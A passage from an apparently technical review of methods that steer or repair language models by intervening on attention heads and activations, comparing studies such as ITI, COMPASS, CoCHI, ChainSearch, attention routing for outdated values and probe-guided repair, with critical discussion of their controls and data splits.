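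Li, Patel and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, fitting the heads and directions on half of the questions, testing on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The test questions were therefore not used for fitting, but they came from the same benchmark and had the same purpose. The researchers also applied ITI without refitting to two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores rose on all three, by less than five points each. This is modest evidence of transfer, but more than many later studies offer.

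They compared their directions with random ones, but not their heads with random heads. Their result therefore supports the choice of direction much better than it supports the use of probes to choose heads.

### Heads that detect a property without controlling it

Later work suggests that choosing heads with probes is the weak part of the method. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, Cai, Hu and colleagues tested whether an intervention could replace a written instruction. They paired 100 questions with copies that added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, and collected activations just before the model began its answer. They then used these activations to steer the model on 200 new questions without the instruction.

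One instruction was to end with the sentence "Hope this helps!" In Qwen3-8B, 650 of the 1,152 heads had probes that correctly classified all 40 validation examples, yet ITI produced the sentence 0.0 percent of the time. Every other steering method in the comparison also scored zero on that task, so we cannot conclude from this result that ITI's choice of heads was at fault.

The lowercase task is a better comparison. Probes on 745 heads were perfect, but ITI again scored 0 percent. Four methods that add a vector to the residual stream scored between 82 and 89.5 percent. Cai and colleagues chose each method's best setting using the same 200 questions they tested it on, which would have helped ITI as much as the other methods.

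One prompt in each pair contains the instruction and the other does not, so a probe can succeed just by detecting the extra words. Hundreds of heads carry that information, and when 745 heads tie for 48 places, the selection depends on the tie-breaking rule. Cai and colleagues offer shortcuts of this kind as a plausible explanation, and recommend choosing heads by the effect of intervening on them. Their experiment does not rule out that pushing 48 heads separately is a poor way to produce lowercase text, whichever heads are chosen.

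ITI has also done badly as a baseline in other studies. Ren and colleagues found that it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.9 to 39.8 percent but did not affect Gemma-2-9B's. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, from 42.4 to 23.6 percent, but raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 66.8 to 73.8 percent.

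These figures come from researchers promoting rival methods, on tasks that ITI was not designed for. The intervention strength, α, may also have been wrong. Dutta and colleagues tried α from 8 to 32 and report a best accuracy of 23.6 percent for ITI. A value close to zero would have left accuracy near 42.4 percent, so even the weakest setting they tried was too strong for those heads.

### COMPASS: choosing heads by their predicted effect

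Dutta and colleagues used ITI's formula for shifting activations but chose the heads differently. They asked a model for direct answers to maths problems and graded them. They then took each head's activations at the last token of the prompt and computed its direction from the difference between problems the model got right and problems it got wrong.

They then estimated what a push on each head would do to the first word of the answer. In one model, correct answers tended to start with "To" (as in "To find the total...") and wrong ones with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. Let Δp be the list of differences in how often each token came first in correct and in wrong answers. The score of a head is

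s = Δp · (W_U W_O σθ)

The matrix W_O converts the head's output into a change in the residual stream, and W_U converts that change into logits. A high score means that the change favours the opening words of correct answers. The score is a prediction that ignores every layer between the head and the output, although Dutta and colleagues call the heads they select causal. The prediction is most reliable near the end of the model. They searched only the last few layers, where the scores are highest, and steered the eight heads with the highest scores.

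For GSM8K and MATH (the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from), they used 1,600 problems, half answered correctly, to compute the directions and rank the heads. They used another 300 problems to choose the layers and the strength. They ran the test problems once, after settling these choices.

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three test sets. Two of the models were also tested on new datasets with the heads, directions and strength frozen. GSM-Plus consists of altered versions of GSM8K's test problems, and HARP contains harder problems from US mathematics competitions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

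| Model | Source of the intervention | Gain on its own test set | New dataset | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 16.9 | GSM-Plus | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 13.6 | GSM-Plus | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 2.8 | HARP | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 22.6 | HARP | 13.7 |

Most of the gain remained in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the gain was small to begin with. This is good evidence that a fixed change to eight heads transfers between sets of maths problems. But the figures are net gains, so they don't show how many correct answers the change made wrong.

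The controls are less convincing. Dutta and colleagues ran them on Llama and MATH-500, the combination with the smallest gain. In this experiment, the unaltered model scored 40.8 percent. It scored 45.0 percent with the chosen heads changed, 41.1 with random heads from the same layers changed, and 39.7 with the chosen heads changed in a random direction. The gap between chosen and random heads is about 20 problems out of 500. The score used to choose heads is also higher for heads with a large push, so the chosen heads probably received a bigger push than the random ones.

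Reversing the direction had a much larger effect, lowering Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0 to 46.8 percent and Qwen's on MATH-500 from 53.8 to 28.0 percent. The direction clearly affects accuracy, but it may not encode correctness.

The prompts told the models to give the answer directly, and Qwen's also told it not to show any working. With the intervention, the models showed working anyway. In one example, Llama's direct answer to a question about milking sheep was 15 kg. The steered model began with "To find the total", worked through the two halves of the flock and arrived at 45. The average GSM8K answer grew from 93 to 143 tokens in Llama and from 68 to 138 in Qwen. When Dutta and colleagues instead asked the models to reason step by step, Llama scored 83.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 83.7 percent under steering, and Qwen scored 92.3 percent, compared with 89.8. The practical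 benefit of steering is that its answers are 20 to 70 percent shorter than those from the step-by-step prompt.

The location of the heads suggests the same thing. In the Llama setup for which Dutta and colleagues report the chosen layers, all eight heads are in layer 32, the last one. No later layer processes their output, so the push can affect the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model outputs next. It therefore works much like a fixed bonus for certain words, such as "To". If so, the habit of starting with an explanation may be most of what transfers to HARP, and forcing every answer to begin with "To" might achieve much of the gain. Dutta and colleagues do not report that comparison.

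### CoCHI: switching off heads linked to confident errors

Ren and colleagues gave the name CoCHI to their method of switching off heads linked to confident errors. Its main aim is calibration, which means that a model's confidence should match how often it is right. They measure it by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

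ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 means confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

CoCHI finds its heads on at most 40 examples per dataset, up to 10 for each combination of correctness and confidence. Ren and colleagues repeated the search for each of five multiple-choice datasets and kept only the number of heads to switch off the same across datasets. According to the appendix, this number was ten for Llama-3.1-8B and eight for the other two models, although the main text recommends six to eight. They do not report switching off the heads found on one dataset, such as medical questions, and testing the model on another, such as science questions. Their results are therefore, at best, evidence about whether the intervention works on new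 questions from the dataset used to find the heads.

Even that depends on the data splits, which are unclear. Ren and colleagues drew the 40 examples for fitting from a separate pool. They then tried every number of heads from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest ECE, provided that accuracy fell by no more than one percent. But they do not say which questions they used to make this choice. If they used the test questions, those were no longer held out.

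CoCHI's gains are small. The natural comparison is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number learned from separate data, changing the model's confidence but not its choice of answer. For Llama on MMLU, expected calibration error was 0.057 with temperature scaling and 0.049 with CoCHI. Accuracy was 60.1 percent with temperature scaling and 61.2 percent with CoCHI, but CoCHI's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs. On OpenBookQA and MedQA, CoCHI improved Llama's calibration and slightly lowered its accuracy.

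CoCHI's advantage on MMLU also depends on the threshold between high and low confidence. Ren and colleagues tried six thresholds and used 0.5, which had the lowest ECE. At four of the other five, the ECE was between 0.064 and 0.071, worse than temperature scaling.

As a control, Ren and colleagues switched off a random set of heads of matching size, but they do not specify the size. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 21.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. It would be surprising if removing ten random heads, about 1 percent of those in Llama, destroyed the model's ability to answer. The random set may instead have matched CoCHI's full list of candidates, before it was narrowed to the top few. Switching off that full list produced a similar accuracy of 21.9 percent. If so, the control provides little evidence about the final ten heads.

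### ChainSearch: a readable signal that does not help

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model reason more accurately. They trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out its whole search, marking each point where it abandons a path and goes back. It solved about 71 percent of test problems.

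The splits are stricter than in the other studies. Two puzzles with slightly different numbers can have the same solution, so Nwadike and colleagues put all puzzles with the same target into the same split. They used 83,354 written searches to find directions and 15,899 to choose settings, and drew test examples from another 16,114.

Probes predicted from the model's activations whether it would reach the right answer, and they did better than chance even early in a search. By the end, a probe given one successful and one failed attempt would rank the successful one higher about 94 percent of the time. This late result is less impressive because the model has often already written down the target or failed to find it by then.

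Pushing the activations along these directions hardly helped. Nwadike and colleagues tested three kinds of direction on attention heads, each on 256 held-out problems with and without the push. No attention-head setting in their main comparison corrected more than five problems. A direction based on the difference between average activations corrected five and broke four that the model had solved without the push. A direction optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely corrected five and broke three.

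The losses from steering all 22 heads could be due to chance. The probes' own directions corrected three problems and broke seven. If ten outcomes changed at random, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34 percent of the time. The test does rule out a large benefit, since a gain as big as the one COMPASS achieved with Llama on GSM8K would have meant about 43 more correct answers out of 256.

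Nwadike and colleagues also tried intervening on random heads and other parts of the model, using different strengths, and reversing the directions, but found no consistent improvement. Intervening at several points during the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The interventions did affect the length of the searches and how often the model backtracked.

The failure of the directly optimised direction is the most informative, because the researchers trained it to raise the probability of a correct final answer. They trained it on searches that the model had already written, but in the test the model had to write a new search. The direction may have failed because it helped the model state a solution at the end of a search but not find one, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

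### What might explain the different results

ChainSearch used far more examples than COMPASS and CoCHI and had the strictest splits, so neither a shortage of data nor careless testing can explain its failure. Relying on probes alone cannot explain it either, because two of its three kinds of direction did not come from probes.

Some direct evidence suggests that the location of the intervention matters. In the lowercase test, activations from the same prompts worked in the residual stream but failed in ITI's heads. COMPASS's chosen heads did slightly better than random ones. In ChainSearch, however, changing the location did not help.

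A more speculative explanation is that adding a constant vector works when the model already has a better way of answering and only needs to switch to it. The models in the COMPASS experiments could solve many more problems by writing out their working, but the prompt had discouraged this. The ChainSearch model always wrote out its search, so it had no obvious better way of answering to switch to. A constant vector can make one way of answering more likely, but it is harder to see how it could supply the right next step for each puzzle.

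The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. The ChainSearch model is more than a thousand times smaller than the models used with COMPASS, and it handles only one game. A more direct test would apply COMPASS to models that are already reasoning step by step. If the gain disappeared, the direction would mainly be making models write out their reasoning. Any gain that remained would have to come from some other effect that helps them get the answer right.

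## Changes computed afresh for each input

A rule that computes the change from each new input can favour "reading" in one conversation and "jazz" in the next, which a constant vector cannot do. The researcher stores which heads or layer to change and how to compute the change.

A rule that computes a new change for each input still needs a target. For inputs outside the discovery examples, that target has to come from a program, a user or the model itself. If any of these already has the right answer, the intervention has little left to correct.

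### Answers that use an outdated value

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied an error they call stale binding. In one dialogue, a user says visual material suits them, later switches to reading, and near the end mentions that visual was an earlier choice and no longer applies. When the user then asks for their latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual".

The errors come from the old values, not from the length of the prompt. In a simpler test, the prompt assigned several values in turn to one variable, with unrelated lines in between. Of Qwen's 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable, and the model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without the reassignments. Stronger models stay accurate through more updates. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly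 first, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

Newer models still often fail when the updates depend on each other. Given a log of 2,048 operations that move items between slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the current item in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. But Guo and colleagues could examine and repair only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only on the simpler tasks.

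### The current value is still readable

To test whether the model had lost the current value, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream at the position where the answer begins. The probe chose among the 21 values that appear in the dialogues, and they tested it only on held-out dialogues. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.2 to 6.4 percent with shuffled labels. The residual stream therefore still contained the current value in a form that a linear probe could read, although the model may not use it in that form.

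They then looked for the step at which the model comes to favour the old value. They took 120 synthetic prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and built a partner for each by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. The values and their positions stayed the same, but the old values no longer belonged to the variable in the question, and the model answered correctly. The table shows how much of the gap in answer scores they recovered, on average, by copying one part of the partner prompt's run (the reference run) into the failing run.

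| Part copied from the correct run | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Keys of the current value | −21.3% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

The 78.1 percent is weak evidence, because the late residual stream of a correct run already contains the answer. The keys are more informative. Keys affect only where a head attends, so copying the old values' keys helps by making those positions less attractive. (In the recipe study by Jiang and colleagues, the fault lay mostly in the information passed on.)

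Attention measurements fit this account in Qwen but not in Llama. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the attention to current and old values went to the old ones. This share was 19.4 points higher on errors than on correct answers in Qwen, but 1.2 points higher in Llama, a difference they could not distinguish from zero.

### Head removal and timing in Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M makes the same error and has only 144 heads, so Guo and colleagues could remove each one in turn. They used one set of examples to identify heads that promote old values, then removed those heads on another set. This corrected 38.4 percent of 73 held-out errors, compared with an average of 8.7 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Some random sets did much better than that average, and their 95 percent range reached 29.9 percent, which overlaps with the interval around the main result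 (27.4 to 49.3 percent).

An earlier estimate, which used the same examples to choose the heads and to test them, was 6.4 points higher. The difference is the selection error described in the previous section, measured on a real model. Its size is uncertain because there were so few errors to correct.

A single attention head gave the current value an average attention weight of 0.57 on correct answers but only 0.08 on errors. The information it would have passed on from the current value was about equally useful in both cases. Replacing selected inputs to the head's keys recovered 75 percent of the gap in answer scores on held-out pairs, compared with 6 percent for random inputs.

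Another experiment on the same model tested whether a repair lasts. Guo and colleagues replaced the key at the update, where the user states the new value, with the key from a matching dialogue that the model got right. When the question came immediately after the update, this corrected 92.8 percent of failures. When the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old value, the same replacement corrected only 8.7 percent. (The match with the figure for random heads is a coincidence.)

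A repair found on short prompts could therefore fail on longer ones, even though its immediate effect is the same. One way to avoid this is to intervene at the last position of the prompt, where no later text can undo the change before the model starts to answer.

### Shifting attention from old values to the current one

Guo and colleagues' repair acts at that position. In selected heads, it adds a bias β to the attention score of every token of the current value and subtracts β from the score of every token of an old value, before softmax:

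s′ = s + β for the current value

s′ = s − β for old values

All other scores stay the same. Guo and colleagues call this routing.

Suppose a head can attend to just two positions, and that the old value has a score of 1 and the current value a score of 0. The current value's weight is

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72 ≈ 0.27

and the old value gets the other 0.73. With β = 1, the current value's score becomes 1 and the old value's becomes 0, so the two weights change places. In general, the bias multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β = 1.

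Old values can also take most of the attention because there are more of them. If a current value and four old ones have the same score, the current value gets only 20 percent of the attention. A bias of 1 raises this to about 65 percent. Guo and colleagues use a one-layer model to make the point that each added old value reduces the current value's share, even if the current value is unchanged.

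In the fixed version of routing, β is the same for every input. The adaptive version measures the ratio of current to old attention in each head and adds just enough bias to reach a target. If δ is the logarithm of the existing ratio and m is the target, then

β = (m − δ) / 2

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. In the two-position example, δ is −1. A target of 4, which Guo and colleagues used for most models, gives β = 2.5 and raises the current value's weight to 0.98. A head that already meets the target stays as it is.

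For the adaptive version, they used 120 dialogues to rank the heads by how strongly a small bias in each would shift the answer. They used another 120 to choose the number of heads and the target, and tested the result on 960 more. The reminder in the table is a simple alternative: a sentence giving the current value, inserted just before the question. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent.

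| Model | Bias | No change | Routing | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 | 156 of 158 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 | 266 of 266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 | 400 of 400 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 | 51 of 52 |
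| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 | 452 of 452 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 | 361 of 361 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 | 383 of 389 |

These gains are very large, with almost no damage. In control tests, adding the bias at random positions changed accuracy by less than half a point on average, and reversing its direction made every model worse. The control for adaptive routing, which applied the same rule in random heads, also lowered average accuracy in all five models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, routing did no better than random heads.

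Adaptive routing looks far better than fixed routing, but no model received both, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap. The choice of heads probably explains more. On Qwen2.5-7B the fixed bias was 8, which multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by almost 9 million. An adaptive rule with the same maximum could hardly have shifted those heads' attention further. But the fixed version changed only eight heads, while the adaptive version changed 16 or 32. For Qwen2.5-14B, Guo and colleagues also chose heads by how their attention differed between failed and correct runs, but such a difference does not show that the heads control the answer.

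Qwen2.5-7B's eight heads from the earlier synthetic task still corrected 43 percent of the old-value errors in the dialogues when only the strength was adjusted on them. This weaker result is therefore the study's best evidence that a set of heads carries over to a different kind of prompt.

Routing corrected 85 percent of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, even though attention to old values hardly differed between errors and correct answers in that model. As with patching, correcting an error by changing one part of the model does not show that the error arose there.

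### The parser that finds the current value

Routing requires identifying the tokens that hold the current value. Guo and colleagues find them with a parser that applies fixed rules to the text. It identifies the variable in the question, scans the user's messages for updates to it, and takes the latest one. They acknowledge that the parser could answer the question by itself.

For these questions, the sensible fix is to print the parser's output. If the model has to write the answer, the reminder is simpler than routing and more accurate in four of the seven models. Routing is clearly better in both Llama models and Gemma, which suggests that some models don't make full use of the right answer even when it is stated plainly in the prompt. Routing would be more useful on tasks where the model has to reason with the current value, such as planning a meal around a changed diet. However, Guo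 and colleagues tested it only on direct questions with answers of at most eight tokens.

The test dialogues are new, but they use the same three variables, 21 values and sentence templates as the calibration dialogues. The parser depends on those templates. It ignores any message that contains both "still thinking about" and "compare options", because the dataset uses these phrases when a user mentions an old value without returning to it.

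Half of the dialogues contain a message like this, and people might disagree about what it means. Someone who is "still thinking about" vegan food when they compare options may well be changing their mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded the message to state that the old value no longer applied, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those dialogues rose from 12.3 to 62.5 percent without any intervention, and GPT-4o's rose from 79.7 to 98.5 percent. Some of the errors that routing corrected may therefore have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, but Guo and colleagues did not repeat the routing experiment with the clearer wording.

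### Letting a probe supply the target

A probe can find a target without a parser by searching the model's activations for the answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on a matching task. The prompt lists six nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler. The model must then name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are random, so the model cannot have learned them in training. The repair has three steps.

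1. On a third of the examples, train a probe to identify the right action word from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. For each action word, also store the average activation, μ.
2. On another third, choose the layer at which the probe is most accurate when the model is wrong.
3. On each test example, compare the probe's answer with the model's. If they agree, do nothing. If they differ, push the activation from the average for the model's word towards the average for the probe's word:

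h′ = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation h, and u is the direction from μ_model to μ_probe, scaled to length 1. The vocabulary has up to 25 action words, so the method stores at most 25 averages and selects two of them for each input.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table gives percentages. "Right target" means the researchers replaced the probe's answer with the correct one.

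| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's target | Errors repaired, right target | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 94 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 88 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 54 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 94 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 18 | 86 |
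| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 100 | 94 |

The two columns of repaired errors show two reasons the intervention fails. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it works when given the right target, but the probe often supplies a wrong one. In DeepSeek-Coder, even the right target repairs only 18 percent of errors, so a better probe would barely help. Random pushes of the same size repair 2 to 18 percent of errors.

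Preservation ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, much lower than with routing, because the probe sometimes overrides a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36 percent of its correct answers, and its overall accuracy rose only because it had few correct answers to begin with. With the same rates of repair and preservation, a model that started above 46 percent accuracy would get worse.

As with the parser, anyone who trusts the probe could print its answer directly. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not report the probe's own accuracy in this experiment, so it is unclear whether steering the model works any better than using the probe alone.

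Putting the probe's answer into the prompt as a reminder raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, although on a slightly different version of the task. In DeepSeek-Coder the gain was 40.7 points. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because such a gain requires correcting at least 57 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's failures, and the probe named the right word on only 14 percent of them on the same version of the task. The reminder experiment used a different layer, which may explain part of the gap.

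### Where the probe stops working

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether a stored probe still detects errors when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler changes. They treated disagreement between the probe and the model's output as a warning sign, and compared this signal with the model's own confidence. The probe detected errors better than the model's confidence did on six models under each single change, and on five of them under two changes at once. On the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it did worse under two changes. The study has no matching test of the repair, which needs the probe to identify the right word as well as detect an error.

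The repair worked less well outside the Pythia family in a separate implementation that did not tune the layer and strength for each model. It corrected 24.5 to 59.3 percent of failures in four Pythia models, but at most 18.9 percent in four small models from other families. Even when given the right target, it corrected only 13.0 to 37.8 percent in those four, so a better probe would not have helped much.

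The probe was also inaccurate on the error that Guo and colleagues studied. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's failures fell to 0.307, close to the accuracy of picking at random from the words in the prompt. Guo and colleagues, however, could read updated values easily in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and with above-chance accuracy in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The two studies used different prompts, probes and layers, which may explain the conflict. It is still uncertain whether a probe could replace Guo and colleagues' parser.

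In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied the same repair to versions of Pythia-1.4B saved at different points in training. After 8,000 training steps, the repair fixed 239 of 298 errors with the correct target but only 56 with the probe's target, and using the probe's target lowered overall accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. At the end of training, it fixed 241 of 271 errors with the correct target and 174 with the probe's. In this model, the intervention already worked well early in training when given the correct target, and most of the later improvement came with the probe's target.

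Ravulapalli and Chadha also question the idea that the model "knows" an answer that is missing from its output. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives option 0 a logit of 0 and option 1 a logit of Z − 2. The model always chooses option 0, because the other logit is −2 or −1, but the right answer can still be recovered exactly from that second logit. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its logits, and could not detect a difference between the two on the fully trained model's errors. A repair that worked on the logits might therefore do as well as one that changes activations, and would not need access to the model's internals.

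### One fixed direction for every error

Two earlier studies used probes or labelled activations to find a single direction, then applied it to every input. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried six intervention strengths in each of seven models and corrected none of the wrong answers to trivia questions. A direction that separates true answers from false ones does not specify which city or actor the model should name, and in many cases the model may never have learned the fact.

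In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a fixed direction is more likely to work. Qwen2.5-7B had to flag emergencies in descriptions of patients, so every missed emergency needed the same correction. A probe separated emergencies from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the best steering direction corrected only 19 of 79 missed emergencies and turned 4 of 65 correct detections into misses.

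The probe's score probably overstates how well the model's activations separate emergencies from harmless cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 emergencies specifically for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which texts physicians had written would score about 0.83. Even so, the result suggests that knowing the target in advance doesn't guarantee a repair.

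### Targets that give less than the answer

A rule is most useful when its target is easier to find than the answer. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes SpotLight, a method in which the user marks the words that matter and a rule sets how strongly to bias attention towards them. The bias is the logarithm of the ratio of the words' target share of attention to their current share, or zero if they already meet the target. If the marked words hold 10 percent of attention and the target is 30 percent, their weight triples before rescaling and their share ends up at 25 percent. The user needs to know which instruction the model tends to ignore, but not what a good response would be.

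The model can also select the passage itself. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) first prompt the model to copy out the sentence that best supports an answer. They match this to a sentence in the original text, then raise the attention on that sentence in selected heads while the model answers. According to the text in one example, the Continental Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776, and issued the Declaration two days later. Vicuna-7B gave July 4 as the date of the vote, but answered correctly with the extra attention.

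With Llama-3-70B, the method beat a prompt that repeated the chosen sentence by an average of 8.99 percent on two question-answering datasets. This is better evidence of practical value than the routing results, because the model had to find the passage without a parser or labels. However, if the model picks the wrong sentence, the rule amplifies the mistake. Rules that boost whatever already attracts attention have the same problem, because they boost wrong cues as well as right ones.

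*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as a country's capital. The method runs the prompt twice, saving the outputs of a few attention heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second, to favour either the prompt or the model's memory. The activations come from the new input, and four examples are enough to choose the heads, but the user has to decide which source is right.

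Removing the same attention heads can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Li, Chen and Tong ranked heads in Gemma-2B by how much removing them made the model favour the prompt over what it had learned in training, using prompts where a single sentence contradicted that knowledge. When a whole persuasive paragraph contradicted it instead, removing two of the top four heads had the opposite effect. Their method therefore keeps only heads whose effect is consistent across the kinds of conflict in the discovery set, but the effect may not be the same for other kinds.

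Computing the change afresh has no clear advantage when every input needs the same steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compared vectors computed separately for each of 30 German prompts with the average of those vectors. The average succeeded on 80 percent of the prompts and the separate vectors on 63 percent. All 30 prompts contributed to the average, so this was not a held-out test, but the average may have done better because averaging removed prompt-specific details irrelevant to the goal.

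## Tests that reword the prompt

Most of the tests so far changed the content of a prompt but kept its template. Rewording expresses the same task in different sentences. This may cause an intervention to fail, since the decimal error that Sandoval repaired appeared in one prompt format but not in another, and changing the prompt can also stop steering vectors from working.

Most research on this question searches for the important components separately under each wording and compares the results. This shows how the model's computation varies with wording, but it doesn't test an intervention. Far fewer studies find components with one wording and then change those same components under another, as a stored repair would have to.

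### Scoring edges and comparing circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits made of edges. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. To score the edges, they use pairs of prompts that call for different answers. "The book on the table" needs a singular verb, for example, and "The books on the table" needs a plural one. They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, move the input from corrupted to clean in 200 small steps, and calculate for each edge

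score = Σ s_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the edge's activation at step k, and s_k is how sensitive the output is to it. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit.

EAP-IG, an earlier and widely used method, spreads the total change in activation evenly over the steps. Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the sensitivity is 1, and by 9 in the second, when the sensitivity is 0. The edge's real contribution is 1 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 1, but EAP-IG gives 5 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 5.

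To check a circuit, Wu and colleagues run the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. They then calculate the same ratio as recovery, R. A value near 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's response to the change of prompt.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges across both. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, the index is 50 / 150, or 0.33. This is easy to misread as meaning that a third of each circuit is shared, when half of it is.

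A circuit can change because the researcher drew different examples from the same template (resampling variance) or because the wording changed (rephrasing variance). More data or a better scoring method can reduce resampling variance, but neither will help if the model computes the answer differently when the prompt is reworded. On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, Wu and colleagues' scoring method gave circuits at least as consistent as those from EAP-IG.

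### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

To test rephrasing, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from several templates and identified a circuit for each prompt individually. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks.

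However, the templates for subject-verb agreement differ in grammar as well as wording. In "The author from the cities", the verb has to agree with "author", so attention heads must carry that noun's number forward to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the verb. In "The authors that the pilot", the next verb has to agree with "pilot", which is already at the end. The changed noun is the last word in six of the fifteen pairs of templates. This difference alone could produce two groups of circuits with little in common.

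The templates for another task, indirect object identification, are closer to real rewordings. They vary sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary, where the answer is the name that appears only once. But the circuits for this task are less reliable. Even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, they did not meet the accuracy standard that Wu and colleagues set for the other tasks. In the third task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the templates seem to differ only in a digit of the year.

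### The patch with the opposite effect

In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to patch another. They say the patch worked against its purpose, and they cite the case as a warning about interventions on unseen templates.

Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The score is the probability of verbs that fit the clean prompt minus the probability of verbs that fit the corrupted one. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120, the circuit found on that prompt scored 0.072, and the circuit from the first prompt scored −0.224. Wu and colleagues write that the patch was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. However, the second prompt ends in "parent", which calls for a singular verb.

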